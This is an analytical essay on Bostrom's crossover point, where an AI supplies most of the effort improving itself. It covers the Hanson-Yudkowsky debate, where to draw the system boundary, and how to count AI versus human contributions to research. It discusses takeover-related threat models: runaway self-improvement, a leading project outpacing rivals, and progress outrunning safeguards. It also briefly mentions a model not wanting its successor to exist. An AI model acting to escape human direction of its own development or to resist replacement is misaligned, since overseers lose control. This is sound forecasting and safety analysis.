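# The Crossover Point in AI Self-Improvement and How to Judge Whether It Has Been Reached

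## What the crossover point is

The crossover point is the stage in an AI system's development after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how machines might surpass human intelligence and what could go wrong if they did.

People care where the crossover point lies because progress has different causes on either side of it. Before the crossover, the pace of improvement depends mostly on how many people work on the system, how good they are and what they can spend. After it, the pace depends mostly on how good the system already is, so each gain in ability helps produce the next. According to *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, someone who thinks the crossover is near can concentrate on what such feedback would do, while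 someone who thinks an AI project will find it very hard to produce most of its own inputs should look harder at the arguments about fast progress before that point.

Another worry is that the leading project could pull far ahead of its rivals. Bostrom imagines two projects six months apart, each needing nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover and three more to reach something vastly superhuman. The leader would have a vastly superhuman system three months before the follower reached the crossover.

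### Bostrom's equation

In chapter 4 of the book, Bostrom asks how long it would take to get from a machine of roughly human ability to one far beyond it. The answer starts from a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more capable, weighted by quality, so that an hour from a gifted engineer counts for more than an hour from a mediocre one. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Developers usually find the easy improvements first, so recalcitrance rises, but it can fall again. Bostrom compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where the edges are quick, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are easy because so few places remain.

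Bostrom then splits the numerator by who supplies the effort:

O = O(system) + O(project) + O(world)

The project is the team that builds the system. The world is everyone else whose work the team can use, such as the semiconductor industry and academic computer scientists. The world contributes less than its name suggests, because most of its talent is busy with other things. A project that employs a small fraction of the relevant experts can still contribute more to its own system than all the others do.

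The crossover, as Bostrom states it in a technical box (Box 4), comes when the system's own optimization power "starts to dominate the optimization power applied to it from outside":

O(system) > O(project) + O(world)

An AI system reaches the crossover point when it contributes more effort to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world combined. In a hypothetical case where the system supplies 40 units of effort, its developers 15 and the rest of the world 45, the system has not reached the crossover, even though it does far more than its developers. It has reached the crossover if it supplies 60 units, its developers 30 and the rest of the world 10.

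Bostrom adds in brackets that the system must dominate "across all significant dimensions of improvement". The chapter does not explain this phrase further, and it can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, the system has to supply most of the effort in every area that matters, and the areas Bostrom discusses are algorithms, content (what the system knows) and hardware. A system that did nearly all the work on algorithms and almost none on chips would not have reached the crossover point. On the looser reading, only the total across areas matters, so a large lead in one can make up for a shortfall in another. The strict reading fits the wording better, but the looser one fits the inequality, which has a single sum on each side.

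Feedback strengthens gradually as the system's share of the total effort rises, with no sudden change at one half. Suppose the system's contribution grows in line with its ability, and its ability rises by 10 percent. If the system was supplying a tenth of the total effort, the total rises by 1 percent. If it was supplying half, the total rises by 5 percent. The share therefore measures the strength of the feedback, and one half is a natural place to draw the line. Bostrom writes in the main text of the chapter that after the crossover any gain in capability brings a proportional gain in effort. Strictly, that holds only when the system supplies nearly all of the effort. Box 4 has the safer wording that further improvement beyond the crossover "contributes strongly" to the total effort. Bostrom calls the regime beyond the crossover strong recursive self-improvement.

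Most useful tools are far from the crossover point. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 percent faster. Google's employees spend perhaps a couple of minutes a day using search, or 0.5 percent of their working time, so the improvement saves them 0.05 percent of their time. A system at the crossover would get a hundred times as much feedback from an improvement of the same size. To avoid some ambiguity about who is acting, the post also defines the crossover as the point at which a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs.

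Bostrom acknowledges that this account is qualitative, and he gives no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, an attempt to refute Bostrom's larger argument, also notes the missing units but finds the model useful for making intuitions explicit. Benthall writes the total effort as αI + β, where I is the system's intelligence, α is the self-improving effort the system gets from each unit of intelligence, and β is the steady contribution from outside, such as from a team of researchers. In this notation, the crossover comes when I exceeds β/α. A laboratory that hires better researchers raises β, and so raises the intelligence its system needs to reach the crossover, even though the same hiring makes the system improve faster.

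The speed of improvement still depends on recalcitrance, the denominator. Benthall shows that if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, growth settles towards a constant pace and no explosion follows, whoever supplies the effort. (Benthall is wrong that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom discusses diminishing returns at several points in the chapter, though the worked examples in Box 4 leave them out.) The crossover is defined by who does the improving, which doesn't determine how fast the improvement goes. Bostrom's own numerical trajectories depend on assumptions about recalcitrance that are not in the definition.

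One may also doubt that the crossover would come soon after human-level AI, or at all. Bostrom says only that a system "may" pass it, and expects people to invest money and talent in a promising system before then. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one commenter objects that this investment does not show a crossover will follow, since effort on all sorts of projects goes up all the time without those projects coming to rival the rest of the world as a source of their own inputs. Bostrom does not estimate how large the increase in effort would be or where the crossover lies, and without these estimates we cannot use his argument to distinguish AI from other technologies.

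### Where the idea came from

The idea behind the crossover point is older than the term. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good considered a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

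Good's condition compares the machine's intelligence with that of the cleverest person, while Bostrom's concerns how much of the work the machine does. Either condition can be met without the other. A million copies of a fairly good AI researcher might supply most of the effort in a laboratory without any copy matching the best human there. A single machine cleverer than any human might supply very little of the effort if it were slow or expensive to run.

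In 2008, between Good's work and Bostrom's, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made recursion the centre of the argument in a series of blog essays. He argued that evolution produced human brains, and brains produced science and computers, but nobody used science to redesign the brain itself. An AI able to rewrite itself would close that loop. Yudkowsky expected such self-improvement either to fizzle out quickly or to run away, and thought gradual improvement unlikely.

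Many of the essays belong to a debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky that later appeared as a book. Hanson asked why the same reasoning did not apply to other tools that help to make better tools. The test case was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer who in the 1960s set out to build software that would make its own builders more productive. Engelbart's group produced a great deal but did not set off runaway improvement. Hanson also doubted, more fundamentally, whether one project could ever out-innovate the world it draws on. The crossover inequality puts that doubt in a usable form, since O(system) must exceed a sum that includes O(world).

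### Two conditions called recursive self-improvement

By 2026 "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) had become a common phrase in the AI industry and the press, but usually with a different meaning from Bostrom's. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reserves the phrase for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The *Technical primer* (November 2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute similarly defines it as the full automation of AI research and development, with no human intervention needed. Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026), in Axios, explains it as a model building better versions of itself without human guidance.

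Bostrom's strong recursive self-improvement requires most of the effort to come from the system, but people can supply the rest. The industry's condition, called full recursive self-improvement here, requires the system to do all the work. If both conditions count the same work, the industry's is stricter.

The difference matters when reading company announcements. When Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that recursive self-improvement had not arrived, it was referring to the full version, so the crossover could still be years ahead or already in the past. Of the three futures Anthropic described, it thought the most likely was a middle case in which AI does much of the development while people still choose research directions and judge results. A laboratory could stay in that condition for a long time, past the crossover by some ways of counting, without meeting the stricter test. The AI Security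 Institute's concern covers both conditions. It warns that faster progress could outpace efforts to measure what models can do and to develop safeguards, and that each generation of models shapes the next more as AI does more of the work.

### How developers make and improve a model

Whether an AI system supplies most of the effort depends on what the effort consists of. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, starts as a very large network of adjustable numbers called parameters, which *Understanding AI*, a plain-language guide, likens to knobs. Developers collect and clean an enormous quantity of text, computer code and other data. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a program shows the network pieces of this data, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. The program repeats this step an immense number of times,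 using many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

Pretraining produces a network that can continue a text. Developers train it further to make it an assistant that answers questions or an agent that carries out long tasks. This training uses examples of good work and problems where a program or another model can grade the attempt. Developers then test the model's abilities and safety, and either release it or keep it for their own use.

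Most of a research team's work comes before the big training run. Staff test ideas at small scale, such as a change to the network's design, a new mixture of data, or a better way of grading answers. Many ideas fail, but a good one may act as a compute multiplier, giving the capability of a larger training run for the same computing power. With a multiplier of two, a laboratory can do in one month what used to take two months on the same chips. The tests also need computing power, called experiment compute, which leaves less for the final training run and for paying customers.

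Anthropic divides the human work of AI development into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and monitor training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Famous ideas such as the Transformer, the network design that current frontier models use, appear years apart. Between them, according to Anthropic, progress comes mostly from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again.

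Much of this fits easily into Bostrom's three terms. A laboratory's staff are the project, while chip designers and manufacturers, university researchers and the volunteers who maintain free software belong to the world. The system's own term was close to zero when Bostrom wrote, but it no longer is. AI agents now write code, repair research infrastructure, run experiments and, in some projects, propose and test their own ideas, although the AI Security Institute reports that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

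Chips are harder to classify. Bostrom treats extra computing power as an easy way to improve a system, and so as a reason to think its recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, is low. But he also lists buying computing power among the inputs to optimization power that will grow as a project shows promise. A laboratory that doubles its stock of chips has therefore either found its system easier to improve or put more effort into improving it. If it counts as effort, somebody has to decide whether to credit the chipmakers, the company that paid for the chips, or the AI that runs its experiments on them.

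## Deciding what belongs to the system and what is outside it

Chips are hard to classify partly because Bostrom never specifies where the system ends. He mostly has in mind a "seed AI", a single program that starts out weak and rewrites itself, and such a program has a fairly clear boundary. The boundary is less clear in laboratories in 2026, where one model helps its developers build the next. Thousands of copies of the model run at once, many of them doing work for customers, and some of the ideas and nearly all of the chips come from other organisations.

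Since the crossover matters because of feedback, a sensible boundary takes in whatever carries the gains from one round of improvement to the next.

### Three places to draw the line

The narrowest choice is one trained model, meaning one fixed set of parameters. It is the easiest unit to identify, since a laboratory can name it and outsiders can test it. It also fits Bostrom's wording in the main text, where improvement past the crossover is "mainly driven by the system's own actions". However, a trained model does not normally change its own parameters while it works. It can improve somewhat by writing itself better instructions and software tools, but the large gains come with the next training run, which produces a different model.

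A wider choice is one developer's lineage, meaning the company's successive models and all their running copies. Most of the feedback happens here today, as a model writes code and runs experiments for its successor, which then takes over the work. The company also holds the records, so someone could in principle count the effort. The copies have to be included because the inequality concerns total effort. Copies that customers run are harder to classify. One that drafts letters for a bank contributes nothing to the lineage's improvement, but one that helps a university group find a better training method does contribute if the developer later uses the method.

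The widest boundary includes all AI systems in the world. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, a newsletter essay, argues for looking at AI research as a whole, where it sees the early stages of "systemic recursive improvement". Its example is automatic differentiation. Training a network requires gradients, which show which way to adjust each parameter, and researchers used to derive them by hand for each family of models. Theano, a free program, automated this work and made neural networks accessible to far more people. Theano was not an AI, but an improvement that an AI made to a shared tool would spread in the same way, whichever company's AI made it.

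The worldwide boundary helps show what is driving the field, but it is little use for judging whether one company is about to pull ahead. It does not make the crossover easier to reach, because it adds to both sides of the inequality. Every AI now counts on one side, but since the system being improved is AI in general, everyone who works on any AI system counts on the other.

### Does a successor count as the same system?

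Bostrom treats designing a successor as the same thing, "for present purposes", as a system improving itself. He gives no argument for this, but there is a good one. Suppose there were ten generations of models, each designed entirely by the one before, with no human work at any stage. If a successor counted as a different system, each model's design would come entirely from outside itself and O(system) would be zero throughout, even though it would be hard to find a clearer case of AI ability producing more AI ability.

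If work on a successor doesn't count as work on the system, full recursive self-improvement is also no longer a stricter condition than the crossover. An AI could meet the industry's condition for full recursive self-improvement without ever reaching Bostrom's crossover.

The lineage is only a unit for counting and implies no shared memory or purpose. A model and its successor therefore belong to the same lineage even if they differ in abilities and aims, and even though the older model might not want the newer one to exist. Those differences still matter a great deal for safety.

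Sometimes an AI improves a model that is neither itself nor its successor. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI demonstrated its model GPT-5.6 Sol running the whole of post-training, the stage after pretraining, for a smaller model called Luna. Given only a loosely specified instruction, Sol chose the settings, allocated the chips, started the training and watched the results. A footnote in *Superintelligence* suggests that if one AI is good at improving another, which is good at improving the first, we can treat both as parts of a larger system. Luna would then belong with Sol if it went on to help with research, perhaps as a cheap agent for running experiments. If Luna only answered customers' questions, improving it would not help the system improve further.

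By the same test as in the footnote, two rival companies whose models kept improving each other would form a single system. So the boundary belongs around the lineage as long as most gains stay inside one company, but should be worldwide if gains pass freely between companies.

### Contributions near the edge

Work that AI does under human direction belongs to the system, and the directing belongs to the people. If a researcher asks an agent to try forty settings and write up the results, the researcher has chosen the experiment and the agent has carried it out. It is hard to say how much of the joint result to credit to the choice. *Superintelligence 6* credits more to the system. It gives a hypothetical example in which Google provides so many services to its own staff that a 10 percent improvement in all of them makes the staff nearly 10 percent more productive, and it treats this as the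 crossover. In that example, people do all the research and the system is only a tool. This satisfies the post's definition, in which a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs, but arguably not Bostrom's phrase about the system's own actions.

People wrote nearly all the text that early models learned from, and if all that writing counted as effort, no AI would reach the crossover for a very long time. Another of Bostrom's footnotes addresses this. He writes that a project working in complete isolation gets roughly zero effort from the world, even though its computers, scientific concepts and educated staff come from centuries of other people's work. The inequality compares only the effort going in now, and treats whatever a project starts with as an endowment. Old text is therefore part of the endowment, but the problems and example answers that experts write this year for a laboratory's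 training runs count as effort. The rule has to apply to both sides, so research that earlier models have already finished is an endowment too.

The same rule distinguishes having more chips from having better chips. A laboratory that buys more chips of an existing design is drawing mainly on design work that engineers finished earlier. Improvements in chips come from engineers' current work, which belongs to O(world). If the engineers used the laboratory's own model to design the chip, the model's part of the work belongs to the system.

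A further choice is how much of the chip engineers' effort to attribute to each laboratory. A laboratory that buys a twentieth of the chips could count a twentieth of the effort, or it could count all of it, since the chips would not exist without the whole effort. If it counts all of it, the chip industry's contribution might well be larger than that of any single laboratory's AI.

Bostrom's text is ambiguous about discoveries that rivals publish. In one passage, he counts whatever outside work the project can appropriate and use. In a footnote, he counts only the part of the world's effort that is "applied to improving the system in question". A rival's paper fits the first description but may not fit the second, because it was not written to improve this laboratory's system. I think the most sensible reading of both passages is that outside work counts to the extent that the project uses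 it, whatever its original purpose. Methods that rivals keep secret then count for nothing. Oddly, this means that if every company stopped publishing, each would move closer to the crossover without any improvement in its AI.

Rivals' AI is outside a lineage, just as rivals' employees are. If a laboratory's engineers write code with another company's model, that model's work belongs to O(world). It counts as part of the system only under the worldwide boundary.

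### Can one project outweigh the world?

Whether a single lineage could ever reach the crossover depends on how much help it gets from outside. Robin Hanson has long argued that this help is very large. In "Dreams of Autarky", an essay included in the 2008 exchange published in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he accuses futurists of imagining space colonies, factories and AI projects that can supply nearly all their own needs. He argues that innovation depends on advances made all over the world, and that small isolated groups become more capable over time but remain far behind small groups that trade. Hanson drew a similar lesson from Engelbart's failure to set off runaway improvement: a good tool needs a few key insights and then thousands of small ones, which usually build up across a large community of builders and users.

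Hanson returned to the subject in 2014 with "I Still Don't Get Foom", a response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The essay describes intelligence as average ability over many mental tasks, and argues that a system good at most of them probably needs thousands of good modules. A much better innovator would need better versions of all those modules, and a project on the scale of the atomic bomb could not produce that much innovation. Feedback doesn't solve this problem, because better software also helps everyone else write software. Secrecy stops others from building on the project's gains but deprives it of the revenue it needs to grow. Hanson compares Bostrom's picture to that of someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging an industry alone.

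Hanson's evidence is mostly about innovation in general. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he cites research suggesting that innovation consists mainly of many small advances, with an occasional bigger one, and says that no academic field shows large lumps of progress when measured by citations. His argument about modules holds up less well, because a modern language model acquires thousands of skills from one training process instead of having each one built separately. But it learns them largely from text in which people recorded what they had worked out, so it still depends on the outside world, as Hanson stressed, although Bostrom's rule about endowments excludes most of that dependence from the count.

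Yudkowsky replied in 2008 that improvements would stay local. AI programs of that time had such different designs that they could share raw data but hardly anything they had learned. Modifying its own code would be much easier for an AI than packaging the change for another AI written differently. This argument also looks only partly right today. Developers cannot simply copy parameters between networks of different designs, but frontier models share a basic design, and one model can learn from text that another has written.

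Yudkowsky also considered a less local scenario, in which AIs buy and sell most of their improvements, so that the "improvements the AI makes to itself do not dominate its total velocity". AI as a whole may have reached the crossover in that world even though no single AI has. Yudkowsky thought people would be no safer there, because the AIs could trade insights with one another far more easily than with human brains. Even if Hanson is right that no project outweighs the rest of the world, most of the feedback that worries Yudkowsky could still occur.

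Katja Grace wrote *Superintelligence 6* and, in a comment there, doubted that extra investment would lead to a crossover. It seems to her "an ambitious goal" for a project to rival the world in producing useful inputs for itself. A very large project might keep trading with everyone else and get most of its improvements from them. O(world) also grows if other AI projects are growing quickly or AI is speeding up the industries that supply the project. Grace points out that, before the crossover, an AI could even reach Bostrom's "strong superintelligence", which he measures against humanity as it was in 2014.

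Bostrom had already answered in the book that only outside effort applied to the system in question counts. If one fiftieth of the world's relevant effort helps a given project, the project's AI has to contribute more than that fiftieth and the project's own staff combined. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the crossover requires an AI to out-innovate humanity. Hanson was mainly arguing against a more extreme claim, that one project could overtake the whole world within weeks, and one can reject that claim and still expect a crossover.

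It is a weaker answer to Grace. The useful fraction may be small, but Bostrom expects it to grow when a project looks promising and its results are public. Yet his best-known numerical example holds outside effort constant up to the crossover. Without that assumption, the system has to catch up with outside effort that is also growing, and it might not succeed.

### What trade does to the boundary

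Ben Hoffman extended Bostrom's model to AI projects that trade. He observes that Bostrom's argument for a runaway leader depends on self-improvement being the fastest route to progress, not just a fast one. If an AI can improve faster by dealing with the rest of the economy, its progress is tied to everyone else's. If companies licensed their algorithms to one another, a single winner would be unlikely, since anyone could assemble a leading AI whenever it was profitable. If they kept their algorithms secret, the outcome would be closer to the one Bostrom describes.

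Hoffman's mathematical model has two inputs, hardware (H), which the AI can buy, and software (S), which it can best write for itself. In its general form,

I = H^a × S^b

where I is the AI's intelligence and a and b measure how much each input matters. The AI divides its effort between earning money for hardware and improving its software. If it spends a fraction p on software, then over time S builds up in proportion to p and H in proportion to 1 − p, so intelligence is greatest when p = b/(a + b). When the two inputs matter equally, the AI spends exactly half its effort on earning money, whatever the price of hardware, as long as that price stays fixed.

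Whether this AI has reached the crossover depends on who gets credit for the chips. No person works on its software, and it pays for every chip. If the chips count as its own contribution because it earned the money, it supplies all of its improvement. If they count as the chipmakers' contribution, half of its improvement comes from outside, and it is exactly at the threshold but not past it. A company's accounts would look the same in both cases.

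### One laboratory under each boundary

A hypothetical laboratory buys all its chips, and its AI does 80 percent of its research. Over a year, 100 units of effort go into improving its models. Its AI supplies 48 units and its staff supply 12. The chip industry supplies 25, counting only the laboratory's share of that industry's effort, and researchers elsewhere supply 15 through published work. Other companies' AI does 5 of the 25 units of chip work and 5 of the 15 units of published research.

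If the boundary is worldwide, we also have to count the rest of the field. Suppose other developers and universities contribute 210 units of research, a third of it done by AI, and the chip industry contributes 100 units, a fifth of it done by AI.

| Boundary | Effort from the system | Effort from everyone else | Crossover reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained model, successors excluded | 0 | 100 | No |
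| The lineage, chip progress included | 48 | 52 | No |
| The lineage, chip progress left out | 48 | 27 | Yes |
| All AI, as it improves this laboratory's models | 58 | 42 | Yes |
| All AI, as it improves AI everywhere | 138 | 232 | No |

The single-model row ignores any tools the model makes for itself, but including a realistic allowance for them would not change the answer. The two worldwide rows differ because this laboratory uses AI more heavily than the rest of the field does. People were still doing most of the work across the field, so looking only at the leading laboratory would wrongly suggest that AI was mostly improving itself.

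For claims about a particular company, the lineage is the best default because it follows the feedback and the company can measure it. In this example, the result then depends on whether chip progress is included, so a claim must state this choice to be checkable. Including chip progress is closer to Bostrom's definition, but it makes the crossover sensitive to events unrelated to the laboratory's AI. If chip progress slowed and supplied 20 units instead of 25, the laboratory would cross the line by 48 to 47, even though its models improved more slowly that year.

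## Choosing how to count each side's contribution

In the hypothetical laboratory above, the AI supplied 48 units of effort and the staff supplied 12. Nobody can measure these amounts directly in a real laboratory, so someone has to choose a rule for converting its working hours, code, chips, bills and rate of progress into two comparable amounts of effort.

Whether "most of the effort" has a definite meaning depends on how the contributions combine. In Bostrom's sum, they add up. Suppose the system supplies 60 units, everyone else supplies 40, and progress is proportional to the total. Progress would fall by 60 percent without the system and by 40 percent without everyone else. It is also 2.5 times as fast as everyone else would manage alone, so the system accounts for 1.5 of every 2.5 units of progress, or 60 percent. These calculations all give the same answer, so we can use whichever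 is easiest.

Real research differs from this in two ways. Extra effort usually brings diminishing returns, so halving the effort reduces progress by less than half. People and AI may also need each other. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) illustrates this with farming. If farmers gave up their machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent. If the people left instead, yields would fall by 100 percent, because no one would run the machines. The two losses add up to more than 190 percent, so they cannot both be shares of the harvest.

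### Five counting rules

The most direct rule is to compare the research labour each side does, meaning its thinking, coding and experimenting. Labour is usually measured as the number of hours people would have needed to do the same work. Counting actual hours would understate AI's contribution, since an agent may finish in ten minutes what takes an engineer a day. If AI doubles a laboratory's research labour, the labour uplift is 2 and AI supplies half of the total. In general, AI's share is 1 − 1/uplift.

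This unit gives AI too much credit for work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to separate speed from value in a May survey, partly because people use AI to quickly do extra tasks that were not worth doing before. Kwa (2026), an analysis by a METR researcher that some colleagues disagree with, considers code that AI makes more than 20 times faster to write but that is only 5 to 20 percent as valuable as ordinary code. An agent that writes twenty days' worth of such code adds one to four days of useful work. Kwa also suggests a minimum value. If people choose to spend an hour writing code 25 times faster with AI instead of writing ordinary code by hand, the AI code should be at least a twenty-fifth as valuable as the same amount of ordinary code. This assumes people spend their time sensibly, but Kwa suspects that they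 sometimes write code with AI because it is fun.

Another rule, the removal test, is to take one contributor away and see how much progress slows. Removing the AI shows how much the people rely on it, while removing the people shows how well the AI can do the research alone. It is easy to consider only one of these. When METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in May, it objected that the argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. AI might be making research several times faster even though research would stop without people.

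The removal test also needs a time limit. If a laboratory lost its AI overnight, engineers who had not written code by hand for a year would probably do worse than they did before AI arrived. A year later, they would have relearned the skill, and the laboratory would have hired more engineers.

The progress multiplier compares the current pace of progress with the pace there would be without AI. If AI doubles the pace, it supplies half of the progress, and in general it supplies 1 − 1/multiplier. This equals the share of progress that would be lost without the AI, provided that both calculations use the same hypothetical laboratory without AI. In practice, people often compare the present with the past, when the laboratory also had fewer staff and chips, so they have to work out how much of the speed-up AI caused. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October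 2026* (2026) attempts this for one company. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's main estimates: the pace has roughly doubled, and about 80 percent of the acceleration is tentatively due to AI.

A large gain in labour can produce a much smaller gain in progress. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineers at one company 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The gain in progress is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour and research also needs computing power for experiments. By these estimates, AI supplied 38 percent of the engineering but only 13 to 17 percent of the progress.

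Another approach is to track computing costs as a percentage of all spending on AI research and development, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. The figure is easy to produce because companies already keep these accounts, but it is harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues point out that the percentage could rise for reasons other than automation, such as larger training runs, a change in chip prices or waste. They also suggest tracking the chips that run the laboratory's own coding and research agents, and counting only those would make the figure easier to interpret.

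The price of something can be a poor guide to how much depends on it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley gave an example with gloves in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967). A pair sells for a dollar, and a single glove is worthless. If there are more right gloves than left ones, competition drives the price of a right glove to zero, although every pair still needs one. Similarly, if agents could write far more code than people could direct, the price of that code might fall sharply. AI's share of spending would then fall, even though the laboratory relied on AI as much as ever.

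Shapley's own rule for dividing credit, now called the Shapley value, always gives shares that add up to 100 percent. Shapley describes a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time. Each gets credit for whatever its arrival adds, and we average this credit over every possible order. With only people and AI there are two orders, so

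AI's value = ½ × [AI alone + (both together − people alone)]

Dividing this by what both achieve together gives AI's share. One of Shapley's examples has a landlord who owns a cornfield and peasants who own no land. With a single peasant, neither can grow anything without the other. Whoever arrives second gets credit for the whole crop. Each arrives second half the time, so each gets credit for half the crop.

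The formula needs three numbers: the pace of progress with people alone, with AI alone and with both. These are also enough for both removal tests and the progress multiplier. Chan and colleagues propose experiments to measure them on individual research tasks by comparing teams of people, teams of AI and mixed teams. They warn that the results would depend on the tasks. Long, ambiguous problems favour mixed teams, while well-defined work that can be split up favours AI working alone.

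### When AI can replace people

To see how far apart the rules can be, take a laboratory where an hour of AI labour can replace an hour of human labour on any task. Let H be the labour people do, A the labour AI does, and

progress = √(H + A)

Doubling labour does not double progress, because the laboratory's experiment compute stays fixed and more researchers have to share the same chips. The square root is a simplification, but not a far-fetched one. Kwa cites a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that progress grows roughly as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, doubling progress would then take about 3.5 times the labour, compared with 4 times under a square root.

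If H = 1, A measures AI's labour as a multiple of the staff's. When A = 1, AI does half the labour, and progress is √2, or about 1.41, times what people would achieve alone. Removing either the AI or the people reduces progress by 29 percent. By symmetry, each side's Shapley value is half the total.

Progress doubles only when A = 3, since √(1 + 3) = 2. At that point, AI does three quarters of the labour. Removing AI would reduce progress by 50 percent, whereas removing the people would reduce it by only 13 percent, because AI alone would produce √3, or 1.73. AI's Shapley value is ½ × [1.73 + (2 − 1)] = 1.37, which is 68 percent of the total.

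We could also place the crossover where removing the people would reduce progress by less than half. AI would reach that point at A = 1/3, when it supplies only a quarter of the labour. The removal test can therefore put the crossover at A = 1/3 or A = 3, depending on whether we remove the people or the AI, even though both versions use a threshold of one half.

Measuring contributions by spending can put the crossover later still. If AI's work costs a tenth as much as the same amount of human work, and we count only payroll and the cost of running the AI, AI accounts for half the spending only when A = 10. At that point, AI does 91 percent of the labour and progress is 3.3 times as fast as people would manage alone. But a laboratory would not normally keep paying ten times the price for identical work. If it kept its staff for long at those prices, that would suggest they were doing something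 the AI could not.

### When people are indispensable

Now suppose every research project has two parts that would take people equally long. AI can do one part instantly, and only people can do the other. People used to spend half their time on work that AI now does, so they now finish twice as many projects. For simplicity, let progress be proportional to the number of finished projects.

The progress multiplier is 2, so removing the AI would cut progress by 50 percent. AI also does half the labour, measured by the time people would have needed. But removing the people would cut progress by 100 percent, because AI cannot finish any project alone. The Shapley value for AI is ½ × [0 + (2 − 1)] = 0.5 out of a total of 2, so its share is 25 percent.

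| Case | AI's share of labour | Progress multiplier | Cost of removing AI | Cost of removing people | AI's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces people, A = 1/3 | 25% | 1.15 | 13% | 50% | 32% |
| AI replaces people, A = 1 | 50% | 1.41 | 29% | 29% | 50% |
| AI replaces people, A = 1.29 | 56% | 1.51 | 34% | 25% | 54% |
| AI replaces people, A = 3 | 75% | 2 | 50% | 13% | 68% |
| People indispensable for half of each project | 50% | 2 | 50% | 100% | 25% |

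The table leaves out spending, which depends on prices as well as on the work. The last two rows have the same progress multiplier, but one of the laboratories they describe would hardly slow down if it lost all its researchers, while the other would stop.

Real research lies somewhere between these extremes. Kwa notes that if half the work were a strict bottleneck, AI could at most double the amount of useful code, however fast it wrote. Anthropic reports an eightfold rise in code per person, which Kwa argues is too large for a strict bottleneck between coding and everything else. This is decent evidence against the extreme case, but it is weaker if much of the extra code is long-winded or barely useful, as Kwa admits it may be. It also covers only the split between coding and the rest of research, so a smaller task, such as choosing what to work on, could still be a strict bottleneck.

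If AI did 95 percent of each project instantly and people had to do the remaining 5 percent, output would be 20 times what people could achieve alone, but it would fall to zero without them. Chan and colleagues point out that automating the last human task might greatly accelerate progress while only slightly changing a measure of automation. Someone who saw AI's share of labour rise from 95 to 100 percent could therefore easily think that little had changed.

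The Shapley value and the progress multiplier treat indispensable people differently. As long as AI can achieve nothing alone, its Shapley share stays below half, however much it speeds people up. With a multiplier of 20, for example, its share would be 47.5 percent. That may seem reasonable, since the people could stop all progress by leaving.

The same arithmetic causes a problem if chips count as a third contributor alongside people and AI, and nobody can do any research without them. In half of all orders, AI comes before chips and adds nothing. In the other half it can add at most all of the progress, so its share can never exceed half, even if it does all the research. If people and AI do equal amounts of interchangeable work, chips get 57 percent of the credit and people and AI get about 21.5 percent each. Anyone who uses the Shapley value to judge the crossover has to leave chips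 out or accept that the crossover is impossible.

AI's share can also depend on whether the staff and the copies of the AI arrive together or separately, although this doesn't change how anyone works or how fast the laboratory progresses. When A = 1 in the first laboratory, AI gets 50 percent if all the staff arrive as one group. If a large staff arrive separately and AI still arrives all at once, AI's share drops to about 39 percent, because AI almost never arrives first, when its labour would add the most. If the copies of the AI arrive separately too, the shares match the division of labour, which gives AI 50 percent when A = 1 and 75 percent when A = 3.

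### Cotra's milestones

Cotra's essay turns the removal test into a scale with three milestones. The lowest, adequacy, is reached when removing all the people would cut output by less than 100 percent, meaning that machines can make some progress by themselves, however slowly. At parity, removing the AI slows progress more than removing the people does. People may still be better at many important tasks, but their labour as a whole matters less than AI's. At supremacy, removing the people would speed progress up. Cotra compares this to chess, where a computer does better on a given budget without a human partner.

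Each of the three milestones can apply to AI research or to AI production, which includes chip factories, their equipment and power plants. Treating research and production separately makes six milestones and avoids having to decide whether to count the chip industry's work together with research. AI could reach parity in research long before it could run a chip factory alone.

In her predictions for 2026, Cotra defined AI research and development as fully automated if dismissing all technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25 percent. She calls the figure "pretty arbitrary" and says that it describes AI somewhat beyond parity.

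In the first laboratory, where AI can replace people at anything, AI reaches parity just after A = 1 and full automation at about A = 1.29. At that point people still do 44 percent of the labour, and AI has made progress only 1.5 times as fast. Full automation in Cotra's sense therefore comes well before AI has doubled progress. In the laboratory with the bottleneck, AI doubles progress while still short of adequacy, so neither full automation nor doubled progress is a stricter version of the other. Cotra's condition is also weaker than full recursive self-improvement, which leaves no work for people.

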